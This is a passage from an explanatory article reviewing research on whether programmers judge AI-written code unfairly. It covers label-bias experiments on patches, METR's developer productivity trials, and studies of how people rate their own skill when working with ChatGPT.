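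These reviewers were therefore willing to judge code by its author, but not by whether the author had used AI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the title appeared next to the author's name and photo at the top of the page, while the AI label was one sentence in the description. Some reviewers probably missed the label. Others evidently noticed it, since 28 of 238 written comments mentioned AI when the label said AI had helped, compared with 7 of 236 when it said AI hadn't. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its employees may be unusually comfortable with them.

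Both experiments suggest that people who use AI don't judge an author more harshly for using it. But they don't show that using AI removes the bias, because people who already distrust AI are less likely to use it.

### Two AI patches, one of them called human

In those experiments, a human author had used AI only as a tool. Reviewers may be harsher when they think a machine wrote everything. Butler and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues in which software engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-written. Language models could not yet write much useful code then, so distrust of machine-written patches may have been sensible.

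In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 79 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with two patches that passed the relevant tests. Participants picked the patch they thought was better. The researchers then falsely told them that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice. GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other.

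| Supposed author of the patch they had picked | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 choices (6%) | 2 of 28 choices (7%) |
| AI | 30 of 158 choices (19%) | 2 of 28 choices (7%) |

The students were clearly biased towards the supposedly human patch, and some admitted it. Still, they stuck with the supposed AI patch 81% of the time. Many of those who switched may have been unsure to begin with, in which case the label could have changed their choice without much lowering their opinion of the patch.

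The professionals' identical results are weak evidence that they were unbiased, because they rest on only 28 choices under each label. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be about 13 points in either direction, so the professionals could have been as biased as the students.

The bias may also be weaker for code than for prose, because reviewers can check whether code fixes the flaw rather than relying on taste alone. In Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues' *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people couldn't tell AI-written text from human-written text without labels, but they strongly preferred text labeled "human", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

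An AI label may also make reviewers more careful without changing their decision. A reviewer who is suspicious of AI, reads the code closely and then approves it has taken longer but hasn't undervalued the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how approval decisions differ between AI-written and human-written pull requests.

### Slower, but it felt faster

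In METR's 2025 trial, programmers made the opposite mistake and gave AI too much credit. The 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

According to the trial's abstract, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it, as Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research*. Dubach gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight, but the developers were almost certainly wrong to believe that AI had sped them up a lot.

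Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that developers had to spend a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for results. Waiting takes little effort, which may be why the work felt faster than it was.

The programmers credited AI with a benefit it hadn't provided, so they can't have been protecting their pride against competition from it. Experts in economics and machine learning made the same mistake, forecasting even larger time savings of 39% and 38%. The trial measured time rather than code quality, but it is a good reason to distrust developers' impressions of what AI does for them, whether favourable or not.

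### Developers who won't work without AI

The 19% figure is out of date because it describes tools from early 2025. METR started a new experiment to see what had changed, but reported in February that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). According to Dubach's summary, the experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so both included no change.

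The main problem was selection. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason.

To see how this distorts the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps from the experiment, the measured saving is half an hour out of seven, or 7%.

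METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time each task. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, each task could count as 60 minutes or 20. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than its earlier estimates suggest, but it can't tell from this experiment by how much.

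Developers who turn down paid work because they would have to do it without AI evidently don't undervalue AI. But their refusal doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, since the developers in the first trial misjudged how it affected their speed.

### Do people take credit for the model's work?

AI can also affect how people rate themselves. A developer who ships good code with a model's help might conclude they have become a better programmer. The most direct evidence on this comes from logic problems rather than programming.

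In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question. Afterwards, the participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly, how many they would have got right without AI, and how many ChatGPT would have got right alone.

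| Correct answers out of 20 | Participants' average guess | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The first real average comes from 3,543 people in an earlier study, so that row is a rougher comparison than the others. The spread of answers for ChatGPT alone also shows that at least one person guessed more than 20. But there was no sign of this in two of the four score groups, and their averages were about the same, at 17.7 and 18.0.

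All three guesses were too high, but the one about ChatGPT was the furthest off. The participants also thought that AI had added about five correct answers to their score, when the real gain was about three and a half. On average, they gave the model too much credit rather than claiming its work as their own, and even thought it would have done better without them.

Whether AI makes self-ratings less accurate depends on how you measure accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with 452 people, about half of whom worked without AI, and offered extra pay for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while those without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four points, so AI didn't make the average error larger. But the AI users made fewer mistakes, and they expected only about 43% as many as they made, compared with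 62% for the others. For a programmer deciding how carefully to check code, the ratio of expected to actual mistakes is probably more relevant.

Koch argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) that people judge themselves by the finished product, so AI improves their output faster than their understanding of how good they are. That is plausible, and the junior engineers in Anthropic's trial did understand less of the code they had just written with AI. But people don't always become overconfident after working with AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points on average, and those who had used ordinary AI help underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences between the study's five groups weren't significant.

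### A smaller gap between weak and strong

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. They fitted a statistical model that separates general optimism from noise in people's sense of their own skill. Noise above 1 produces the pattern, and the noise was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it.

In the raw scores from the first experiment, however, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated more than the highest, by 4.5 points compared with 1.7. In the model, this remaining difference arises because everyone is too optimistic and the top scorers have less room to overestimate.

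The pattern may have weakened because ChatGPT made people's results more alike. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and 59% described relying heavily on the AI. If weak and strong solvers mostly submit the same answers, there is less difference in performance for them to misjudge. The change needn't mean that weak solvers got better at judging their own ability.

The same could happen with programmers who accept most of what an agent writes, but Koch notes that the findings still need to be replicated in coding. Programmers know more about AI than most people do, but that may not help them judge their own performance. In the first experiment, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

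### From overrating oneself to misjudging AI

The argument that vanity explains criticism of AI's code has two steps. The first is that programmers overrate their own work, so they wrongly think it is better than a model's. The second is that their criticism of the model's code is therefore mistaken.

The first step works only when the model's code is better than the developer's by less than the developer overrates their own. Suppose a developer's code deserves 50 points out of 100, and the developer thinks it deserves 60. If a model's code deserves 55, the developer will wrongly rank their own above it. If it deserves 45, they are right to rank their own higher, and if it deserves 75, they can still see that the model's is better. Even at 55, the developer will rank the two correctly if they overrate the model by as much as they overrate themselves. The people who used ChatGPT on logic problems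 overrated it by more than they overrated themselves.

The second step is weaker, because most useful criticism doesn't involve a comparison with the critic. If a reviewer says that a database query will break on the name O'Brien, anyone can test that by entering the name, and the reviewer may be right even if they greatly overrate their own skill.

The causes of inflated self-ratings can also lead to different judgments of AI code. Someone who wants to feel superior has a motive to belittle a machine that does the same job. But someone who overrates their own work because they lack knowledge will probably overrate the model's work too when it contains the same mistake. A developer who trusts the faulty `/safedir` check will approve it whether they or an assistant wrote it. This second pattern fits the participants in the Stanford trial who felt safer with an assistant that often wrote insecure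 code.

The best evidence for the first step comes from *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), in which 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little, as the vanity argument predicts. But the people who overestimated themselves most were also weak at the task, so they may have rejected good advice because they couldn't recognise it.

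To test the cause, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave some participants a tutorial that showed their mistakes and explained the right answers. The tutorial made their self-ratings much more accurate. People who had overrated themselves then made somewhat better use of the AI, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. People who had underrated themselves made worse use of it, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. So self-ratings probably affect how much people listen to an AI, but correcting them doesn't reliably lead to better decisions.

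Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating AI's output, while those who trusted AI more thought less critically about it. Confident programmers may therefore find more fault with AI's code partly because they read it more carefully.

No published study appears to have measured both how far programmers overrate their skill and how they rate AI's code. Researchers could combine the skill test from Jørgensen's study with the label experiments. If the vanity argument is right, developers who overrate themselves most should mark code down most when they believe an AI wrote it, and this difference should disappear when the code has no label.

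The maintainers in METR's study weren't told whether a human or an AI wrote each patch, and they accepted a much smaller share of the AI's patches than of the human ones. Label bias can explain that gap only to the extent that they guessed which patches were the AI's. A high opinion of themselves can't explain it, because any strictness it caused would have applied to the human patches too.
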